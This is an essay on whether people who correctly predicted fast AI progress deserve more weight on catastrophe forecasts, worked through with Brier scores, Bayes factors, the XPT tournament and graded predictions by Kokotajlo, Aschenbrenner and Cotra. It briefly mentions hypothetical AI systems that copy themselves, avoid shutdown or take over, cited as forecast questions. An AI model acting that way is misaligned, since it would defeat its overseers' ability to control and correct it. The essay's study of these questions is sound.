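# Weighting AI risk forecasters by their record on AI capability predictions

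## The argument from being right about AI progress

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it ends in disaster, usually called p(doom). The term circulated mainly among specialists until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

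Other estimates are much higher or lower than Hubinger's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks it more likely than not that humans will be gone within ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, without giving a date, and that Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The article adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

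The lowest estimates of AI risk come from people who forecast as a hobby or professionally. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Rose Hadshar and the institute count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among its participants. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. The organisers chose the domain experts for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or biosecurity, regardless of their forecasting record. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

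An outsider has little basis for choosing among these numbers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't really know how much he ought to worry and knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. The natural way to choose is to ask which forecasters have been right before.

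### Why nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, such as reach a certain score on a test. Anyone can check it when the date comes. A catastrophe forecast is an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe disaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting a measurable skill by tying each forecast to an objective outcome, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

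For capability forecasts the method works well. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The Brier score, the most common one, takes the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it, so that lower is better. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will pass a certain mathematics examination by the end of next year. Forecaster A says 80 percent and forecaster B says 20 percent. A system passes. A's score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and B's is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who shrugged and said 50 percent gets 0.25. The rule also makes bluster expensive: a forecaster who really believes 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. (The logarithmic score, the main alternative, punishes a confident miss harder still.)

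A Bayes factor is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave. Here it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A reader who first thought A's and B's pictures of AI equally likely to be right should now favour A's by four to one, based on this question alone.

Suppose we do the same calculation for two forecasters, one who puts the chance of human extinction within the decade at 10 percent and another who puts it at 0.1 percent. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000001, both excellent, and the Bayes factor in favour of the second forecaster is 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two would move to about 53 percent in favour of the second. So ten years without extinction would barely separate Hubinger from a firm sceptic. They would count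 more against Soares, by a factor of at least two, but that is still weaker evidence than A and B supplied by answering a single examination question. Anyone who wants to know whom to believe before the event needs some other test.

### Matthews's change of mind

Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argued for using the record on AI progress as that test, and his argument carries some weight because he used to be on the other side. In 2015, as a journalist, he attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. He knew them as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned for caged hens, but a headline panel at the conference was about AI takeover. In his Vox article about the visit, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he complained that computer scientists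 had talked one another into believing that computer science research was the way to save the world.

That article made two different complaints. The first was that the movement was letting a technology that did not exist distract it from the world's poor. The second was about the numbers. In a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes at length, Matthews objected that the probabilities in arguments for AI-risk charities were "literally just made up". He said a thousand dollars to MIRI might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶, and no one could say which. Scott Alexander replied in the post that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. To reach roughly that figure, he had to combine a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb, a tied election and two lottery wins. He argued that even an invented probability has to be plausible when compared with events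 whose odds people know. Eleven years of AI progress have answered the first complaint but done much less to answer the second, since advances in language models don't measure how much a donation lowers the risk of extinction.

In the 2026 essay, Matthews calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, and he names the habits that misled him. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism and required several imaginative leaps. Meanwhile, people he met at the conference had staked their careers on the technology: Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety laboratory Redwood Research. He also names some more recent forecasters whose predictions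 came close, including Ajeya Cotra and Leopold Aschenbrenner. He concludes by saying that he now trusts those who were predicting transformative AI "and associated dangers" over a decade ago "much, much more".

He puts limits on this. The rule is a "blunt heuristic", he writes, and the people it covers disagree a great deal among themselves. A forecast of 30 percent annual economic growth still meets with his "extreme skepticism", where in 2015 he would have dismissed it outright, and he does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon. What he promises is to listen. It's also worth noticing which claims he promises to listen to: short timelines, sudden job losses, models that improve themselves. Nowhere does he say that anyone's probability of extinction is correct. (He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk,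 which gives him a stake in the subject though no obvious reason to advertise an old mistake.)

### Four premises

Many readers will want to go further than Matthews does, from trusting forecasters on AI progress to trusting them on catastrophe. Matthews supplies material for the argument they need but never states it, so what follows is a reconstruction.

1. These people predicted fast progress in AI, and fast progress came.
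2. Their success shows skill at forecasting AI.
3. That skill extends to forecasting catastrophe.
4. So their catastrophe forecasts deserve more weight than other people's.

Testing the claim that they predicted fast progress requires dated statements specific enough to be proved wrong. It also requires counting the misses along with the hits, for a group whose membership nobody adjusted afterwards. Matthews's own account is loose on this point. He says the people at the 2015 conference shared an "openness" to the idea that AI could prove hugely important, and two of the three he singles out, Askell and Shlegeris, had not yet moved to AI safety full time. Scoring rules can't grade openness, since a person who gave rapid progress a 5 percent chance was open to it but would have a poor Brier score of 0.90. A career choice doesn't reveal a probability either, because someone who thinks the stakes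 are enormous may sensibly base a career on a one-in-ten chance.

A forecaster's success shows skill only if luck can be ruled out. That takes many questions, preferably independent ones, a comparison with other people who answered the same questions, and a count of the equally bold forecasters who turned out wrong. Matthews himself points to the Extropians, an earlier futurist movement, as a case in which this kind of speculation went badly. With AI, some forecasters also helped to make their forecasts come true. The blogger henryaj recalls in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, pushed to devote an entire new supercomputer to one large language model while many colleagues doubted that it would work. henryaj objects on moral grounds that being right about AI led worried people to build the thing they feared. But the episode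 also affects how Amodei's record should be scored. His judgement about scaling was good, and he was in a position to act on it, so his success is evidence of engineering sense at least as much as of foresight about the world at large.

Using a record on AI capabilities to weight forecasts of catastrophe requires evidence of transfer, the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. The direct test would be to check whether people with good capability scores also have good catastrophe scores, but no catastrophe scores exist. The nearest available substitute is a record on smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters of graded sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems give AI less than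 a 0.5 percent chance of causing the largest loss by 2030 and less than a 5 percent chance by 2050. It will be clear whether the smaller disasters happen, so forecasters can be scored on them, and that record would be much more relevant to catastrophe than a record of predicting AI results on mathematics exams.

Even if all of that is established, giving accurate forecasters more weight requires knowing what they believe about catastrophe. If they disagree as widely as everyone else does, trusting them more leaves the overall probability roughly unchanged. The rule for combining several people's probabilities into one must also specify how much more weight the accurate forecasters get.

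### Arrival and conditional risk

The leap from progress to catastrophe is easier to examine once the catastrophe forecast has been taken apart. For any date,

probability of catastrophe = probability that highly capable AI is built by that date × conditional risk

where conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe by that date given that someone has built such AI. Call the other term the arrival probability. The formula leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and a fuller account would add a term for them.

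People often quote one of these quantities as if it were another. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He is quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book Soares co-wrote. His estimate assumes that such AI is built, whereas Hubinger's 10 percent for the next decade already includes the chance that the dangerous systems do not arrive within that time. The two men could therefore agree, even though Christiano's number is twice as large, if both saw an even chance of those systems arriving within the decade.

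Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic gave highly capable AI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 5 percent risk of causing catastrophe by then if it did arrive. Her overall probability of catastrophe by 2050 was 0.40 × 0.05 = 2 percent. A worried forecaster put the same two figures at 90 percent and 30 percent, which makes 27 percent. Progress turns out to be fast, and the sceptic adopts his 90 percent. Her probability of catastrophe rises to 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent, which is more than double her original figure but still a sixth of his. If she had instead kept her own estimate of arrival and adopted his conditional risk, her probability would have risen to 12 percent.

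A record on AI progress is clearly relevant to the arrival probability. In the replies to the forum posting of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter others call Henry says that he once thought a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic", and now grants that the AI safety community was right about progress, or even too pessimistic. He calls this a huge update, and it should be for someone who started where he did. But the arrival probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so with conditional risk held fixed, a person who starts at 40 percent can multiply their catastrophe forecast by at most 2.5, and a person who starts at 90 percent can raise it by only about a ninth.

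Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe still expect it to become very capable. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in spring 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. They debated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. At the end, the median estimate was 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent among the concerned participants. But the two groups' median estimates that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100 were similar, at 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. Dividing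 the first estimate by the second implies that, if AI became that capable, the risk would be about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. This is a crude calculation, because a group's medians may not be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs would be, but no refinement would close a gap that large. By this calculation, becoming certain that powerful AI is coming would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent.

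The participants attributed much of their disagreement to conditional risk. They differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change their views on catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best questions for narrowing the gap by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would catch AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement.

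In the same study, however, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the primary force that determines the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. The two groups therefore agree on the arrival of AI that does most cognitive work, but not on the arrival of AI that holds as much power over humans as humans hold over other species. If "highly capable" means the second kind of AI, much of the dispute is about the probability that it arrives, and a record on AI progress is more informative about that. Even so, correctly predicting test scores is quite different from predicting who will govern the world.

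The two terms can also affect each other. If highly capable AI comes in 2030 instead of 2070, there are forty fewer years for researchers to learn how to control it and for governments to make rules. The sceptic in the worked example might decide that the earlier arrival doubles her conditional risk to 10 percent, which raises her total to 9 percent. The forecasters who were right about speed would then have given her a reason to revise both terms, but they would not have shown her that doubling the conditional risk is correct. To judge that, she would have to look at what they know about controlling AI systems and about governments.

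## What proponents of scaling predicted, and what happened

The argument's first premise is that certain people predicted fast progress in AI and that fast progress came. This premise combines four kinds of claim. Some proponents said that larger models would be more capable, some predicted when particular abilities would arrive, some put monetary figures on the industry's growth, and some said that the result would be dangerous. Each kind should be scored separately, because a person can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

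### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general learning methods keep gaining broad abilities as computing power, data and model size grow. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) gave a well-known early statement of the idea behind it in *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton found a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He expected two methods, search and learning, to keep scaling. He gave no dates and made no claims about the economy or about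 danger, so his essay can be scored only on the direction it predicted, which was right.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied numbers. They measured the loss, which grades how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text it has not seen. The loss fell along simple curves:

- L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network
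- L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training text
- L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C is the computation spent on training, divided in the best way between size and data

Each law holds when the other factors are not the bottleneck, and N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The third law is more sobering, since halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. The regularity of the trends impressed people. They held over more than six orders of magnitude without bending at the upper end, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they would have to flatten eventually.

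These equations don't predict the loss at which a model will learn to do arithmetic or write a working program. Later in 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Its loss stayed on the predicted curve, and it could also learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Soon afterwards, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the bolder claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger networks. He called this the "strong scaling hypothesis" and contrasted it with the view he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers would still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

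Gwern writes that he was highly sceptical of scaling's advocates when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and that he had expected the curves to start bending before models reached 100 billion parameters. He knows of no quantitative prediction that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did. He could calculate that a successor with a thousand times the computation would bring the loss down from about 1.73 to 1.24, but he admitted that he didn't know what it would be able to do. The scaling laws forecast only the loss, and it was a bet that lower loss would go on bringing useful abilities. Some well-informed people expected otherwise. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

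Gwern's side of that bet has won. METR rates AI models by the length of software task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours on this measure. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes systems completing software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results are easy to check. In July several systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Cotra notes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She adds that no AI agent has yet organised a wedding from start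 to finish, and expects that poor reliability and judgement would get in the way.

Gwern was wrong about how companies would respond. He thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". By May 2022, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, he was listing Facebook, DeepMind and Google Brain among those scaling up, and a note dated October 2025 in the original essay answers his question about whether a race would follow with "Roughly, yes". He had predicted the technology well in that essay, but a catastrophe forecast also depends on predicting how institutions will behave. The essay gives no probability of catastrophe to score. It dismisses AI researchers' comments on risk as "meaningless", arguing that they would say the same whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true, but this is a criticism of experts rather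 than a forecast.

### Right for a partly wrong reason

Kaplan and colleagues also advised laboratories with more computation to put most of it into a larger model and only a little into more training text. In their formula, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as roughly C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. A laboratory with a hundred times the computation should therefore build a model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to large models such as GPT-3.

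The advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and data should grow at equal rates, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for ten times as much of each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model of 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have reproduced the equal-growth rule, though the best ratio of data to model size varies with the quality of the text.

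A forecaster might have said in 2020 that language models would improve enormously because companies would make them much bigger, with little extra data. She would have scored well on questions about what models could do by 2023, but badly on questions about how to build the best one. Her conclusion was still right because it needed only the weaker premise that more computation, used well, produces better models.

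The speed of scaling is another example. In 2018 OpenAI's analysis "AI and Compute" reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. This was a reasonable description of those years, but extrapolating from it soon produced large overestimates. Gwern puts the training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10^15 operations a second), compared with an estimated 1,860 for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The two systems were announced about 31 months apart. At the 2018 rate, computation would have doubled nine times in that period, growing more than 500-fold, but it only doubled once. An optimist could therefore have overestimated the growth in computation by a factor of several hundred and still been right to expect a system as striking as GPT-3.

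### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is probably the most admired document in this literature. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023, and continued to 2026. In his story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic, and people pay for them. By 2025 researchers no longer favor making models bigger and instead let them run longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants start doing serious economic work, but world economic growth does not accelerate. He attached no probabilities and expected the real world to diverge quickly, so no scoring rule applies. He challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

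In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer extracted 35 claims from the forecast's entries for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right, and 7 as wrong. (These are the sums of his yearly figures; the totals printed in his table are slightly off.) Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. One of the claims that most impressed him was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. Spicer graded the claims alone in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and a stricter grader might have excluded "the hype is building" as too vague.

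Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo's technical claims did better than his claims about society, and that the story was, if anything, too cautious about capabilities. Kokotajlo expected chatbot growth to slow in 2024 and the chip shortage to ease as new factories opened, and Spicer thought both claims were among the furthest off. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while the story predicted mid-2024, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. AI also beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, three years sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted.

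The published story hardly mentions danger. In a later comment, Kokotajlo disclosed that his median date for advanced AI had been around 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter. He wanted this on the record because he believed many readers with timelines of more than twenty years had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. This weakens the case for using the story as evidence about catastrophe, since the years Spicer graded are ones that both worried and unworried readers could accept. They would have disagreed about the 2027 chapter, but it is unpublished and its events are not due until next year.

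### Forecasts with deadlines

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an inevitable arms race between the United States and China. The most recent check, *How did Leo do* (2026), relies heavily on an AI model, Claude, for its analysis, so its verdicts still need independent checking. It calls revenue his clearest miss. He expected annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure it found in March was $60 billion. Readers objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad.

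These readers were more critical of his geopolitical claims. One saw no evidence of an arms race, which he thought the essay depended on. Another replied that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but without a large state-backed push to scale. A third rated the predictions about capabilities, scaling and investment as on track, but marked the claim that openly available models would fade as wrong.

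Cotra's forecasts are easier to grade, because she registered numbers in advance on questions that somebody else had written. In December 2024 she answered a public survey about the end of 2025. Her own review found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 2 to about 24 percent within a week or so of her answer. She underestimated the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion. The survey may explain part of that error, because it gave revenue for 2024 as $4.5 billion, while a friend of hers found about $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth rate to the higher figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion.

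Her errors then changed direction, from too optimistic one year to too pessimistic the next. In January 2026 she predicted that METR's measure would reach 24 hours by December, but by early March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100. In August she reviewed ten tasks, five of which she had expected AI to manage by the end of the year and five of which she had not, and judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and several verdicts were close calls. Still, the change suggests that she is at least not repeating one bias.

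In April 2025, Kokotajlo co-authored the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates programming and then develops into superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared the measurable predictions with events and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, giving each category of prediction equal weight. A plain average over the individual predictions is 75 percent, but the assessment treats this as a worse guide because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power.

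The 65 percent figure covers very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on the published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters also say that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, but concede that some described things that were already true when they published.

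At 65 percent of the original speed, the leap to superintelligence predicted for 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also allow for slower growth in computation and staff, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo has kept changing his own dates. AI Futures Project reported that in the first quarter of 2026 he moved one of his median forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for AI good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

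### The claims sorted by kind

| Kind | Claim and date made | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Computation-heavy general methods win (Sutton, 2019) | They dominate AI research | Right in direction, no date given |
| Ability | Loss falls predictably with scale (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | GPT-3 stayed on the curve | Right |
| Ability | Put most new computation into model size (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | Equal growth of size and data works better | Wrong |
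| Ability | Larger networks will show more sophisticated behaviour (Gwern, 2020) | Perfect Olympiad scores, day-long software tasks | Right, though size was not the only cause |
| Dates | Training computation doubles every 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | About one doubling in the next 31 months | Wrong if extended |
| Dates | Expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Late 2022 | Too late |
| Dates | AGI by 2027 (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Not yet due | Open |
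| Dates | Benchmark scores for end of 2025 (Cotra, 2024) | Lower on nearly every test | Too early |
| Dates | 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*, 2025) | 74.5 percent | Too early |
| Dates | 24-hour tasks by end of 2026 (Cotra, 2026) | About 12 hours by February | Probably too late |
| Economy | No arms race likely after GPT-3 (Gwern, 2020) | A race began | Wrong |
| Economy | Chatbot growth slows in 2024 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | It did not | Wrong |
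| Economy | $100 billion a year by mid-2026 (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | $60 billion in March 2026 | Behind pace |
| Economy | $17 billion for leading companies in 2025 (Cotra, 2024) | $30.5 billion | Too low |
| Economy | $18 billion for OpenAI in 2025 (*AI 2027*, 2025) | About $20 billion | Nearly right |
| Economy | Impact greater than the Industrial Revolution's within a decade (*AI 2027*, 2025) | Not yet due | Open |
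| Danger | AI takeover in 2027 (Kokotajlo, unpublished draft) | Not yet due | Open |
| Danger | 0.5 percent chance of permanent loss of control by end of 2026 (Cotra, 2026) | Has not happened | Open, and nearly uninformative |

The table has few rows on danger because the proponents seldom put dated claims about danger in writing. Cotra did, giving a 0.5% chance of a permanent loss of control by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, the weight of a forecaster who gave it no chance will rise relative to hers by a factor of only 1 / 0.995, or about 1.005.

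### What "vindicated" can mean

Of the scaling proponents' claims, only the claim that scale brings ability has a strong record, and how strong depends on how the claim is worded. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and from letting models compute for longer each time they are used. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that by early 2026 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it stressed that outsiders can see little. It also thought GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of one base model. If so, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their underlying network did not grow.

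The shift toward reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use fits poorly with the strong scaling hypothesis as Gwern stated it, which held that one can "simply train ever larger" networks. It fits Sutton's emphasis on learning and search much better, since reinforcement learning is learning and the longer computation resembles search. But Sutton's version rules out very little, because almost any advance that uses a lot of chips will fit it. Kokotajlo deserves more credit here than either of them, because he wrote in 2021 that the emphasis would shift from bigger models to longer runs, and named 2025 as the year when the shift would be plain.

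The record also hasn't settled whether language models lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 LeCun still denied that they do. The results since 2020 count heavily against anyone who said that such models would soon stop improving. They count less against LeCun's claim, because a method can improve for years and still stop short of the human level, and because today's systems combine language modelling with other techniques. If one of these systems reaches the human level, LeCun and Gwern could still disagree about whether a language model had done it.

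## How much a correct prediction says about the person who made it

The argument's next premise is that success at predicting AI progress shows skill. The simplest case is a single question on which two well-known forecasters gave different numbers.

### Sixteen percent against eight

In November 2021 Paul Christiano publicly debated how AI would develop with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and Soares's co-author. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon, and settled on whether an AI system built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold at it in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8 percent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, and Christiano, after inviting him to go higher, treated this as exactly 16. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The original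 challenge also required the system to be open source, but Yudkowsky's probability was for the technical capability alone, and according to a later comment under the post, Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky gave an AI system a 16 percent chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so it is odd to say, as people now do, that Yudkowsky was right. Their Brier scores on the question are 0.71 and 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored. The Bayes factor favours Yudkowsky by 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Christiano called this one bit of "epistemic credit", where a bit is a factor of two. If no system had won gold, the factor would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit.

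Some onlookers did better than either man. One commenter on the post gave 30 percent. Traders on a play-money prediction market had the probability at 58 percent until a sceptic bet it down to 40. Even 40 percent is 2.5 times Yudkowsky's figure, a wider margin than his over Christiano.

Christiano originally wrote that a reader who used to trust the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter replied that a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. Both men had thought about the Olympiad question for a few hours at most, and Christiano had never worked in the field. The bet is a poor test of whose general picture of AI is better, which is what people want to know. Suppose only a tenth of the gap between 8 and 16 percent came from their general pictures, and the rest from how each happened to think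 about Olympiad problems that week. Their general pictures would then imply probabilities of about 11.6 and 12.4 percent, which differ by a factor of 1.07.

Christiano did learn something about AI itself from the result. He had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30 to 50 percent. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and by 2.3, so he expected to learn much more about AI than about Yudkowsky. Readers can update their own views of AI in the same way without considering who predicted what. But anyone who does so, and then moves further toward Yudkowsky's views because the result favored his prediction, risks counting the same event twice.

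### Four questions with a common cause

We ought to learn more about a forecaster from four questions than from one. In 2022 the XPT asked its participants about three AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, and AI did better on all four than most of them expected. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

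| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the questions were independent, we could multiply the four factors to get about 65. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI would end up 98 percent confident in the experts'. Independence would also mean that the experts gave the four results together about a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. It's hard to believe that either group thought so, because anyone who learned in 2022 that AI would soon win Olympiad gold would have raised their forecast for MATH.

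The four results are correlated because faster progress in language models raises all the scores together. As an extreme case, suppose AI never wins Olympiad gold without also doing this well on the three benchmarks. The probability of all four results is then the probability of Olympiad gold, which is 8.6 percent for the experts and 2.3 percent for the superforecasters, and the Bayes factor is 3.7.

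A less extreme model gives a similar answer. In this model, progress is either fast or slow, and each of the four milestones has an 80 percent chance if it is fast and a 5 percent chance if it is slow. The experts give fast progress a 25 percent probability, and the superforecasters give it 6 percent. The experts' forecast for any one milestone is then 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24 percent, and the superforecasters' is 9.5 percent. These are close to the averages the two groups actually gave, 24.6 and 9.7 percent. Each milestone considered alone favours the experts by a factor of 2.5, so four independent milestones would favour them by a factor of 39. But in this model the chance of all four is 10.2 percent for the experts and 2.5 percent for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 4.2. A hundred more milestones of the same kind would not raise that ratio, because the milestones are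 evidence only about whether progress is fast, and the groups' probabilities for fast progress differ by a factor of 25 / 6.

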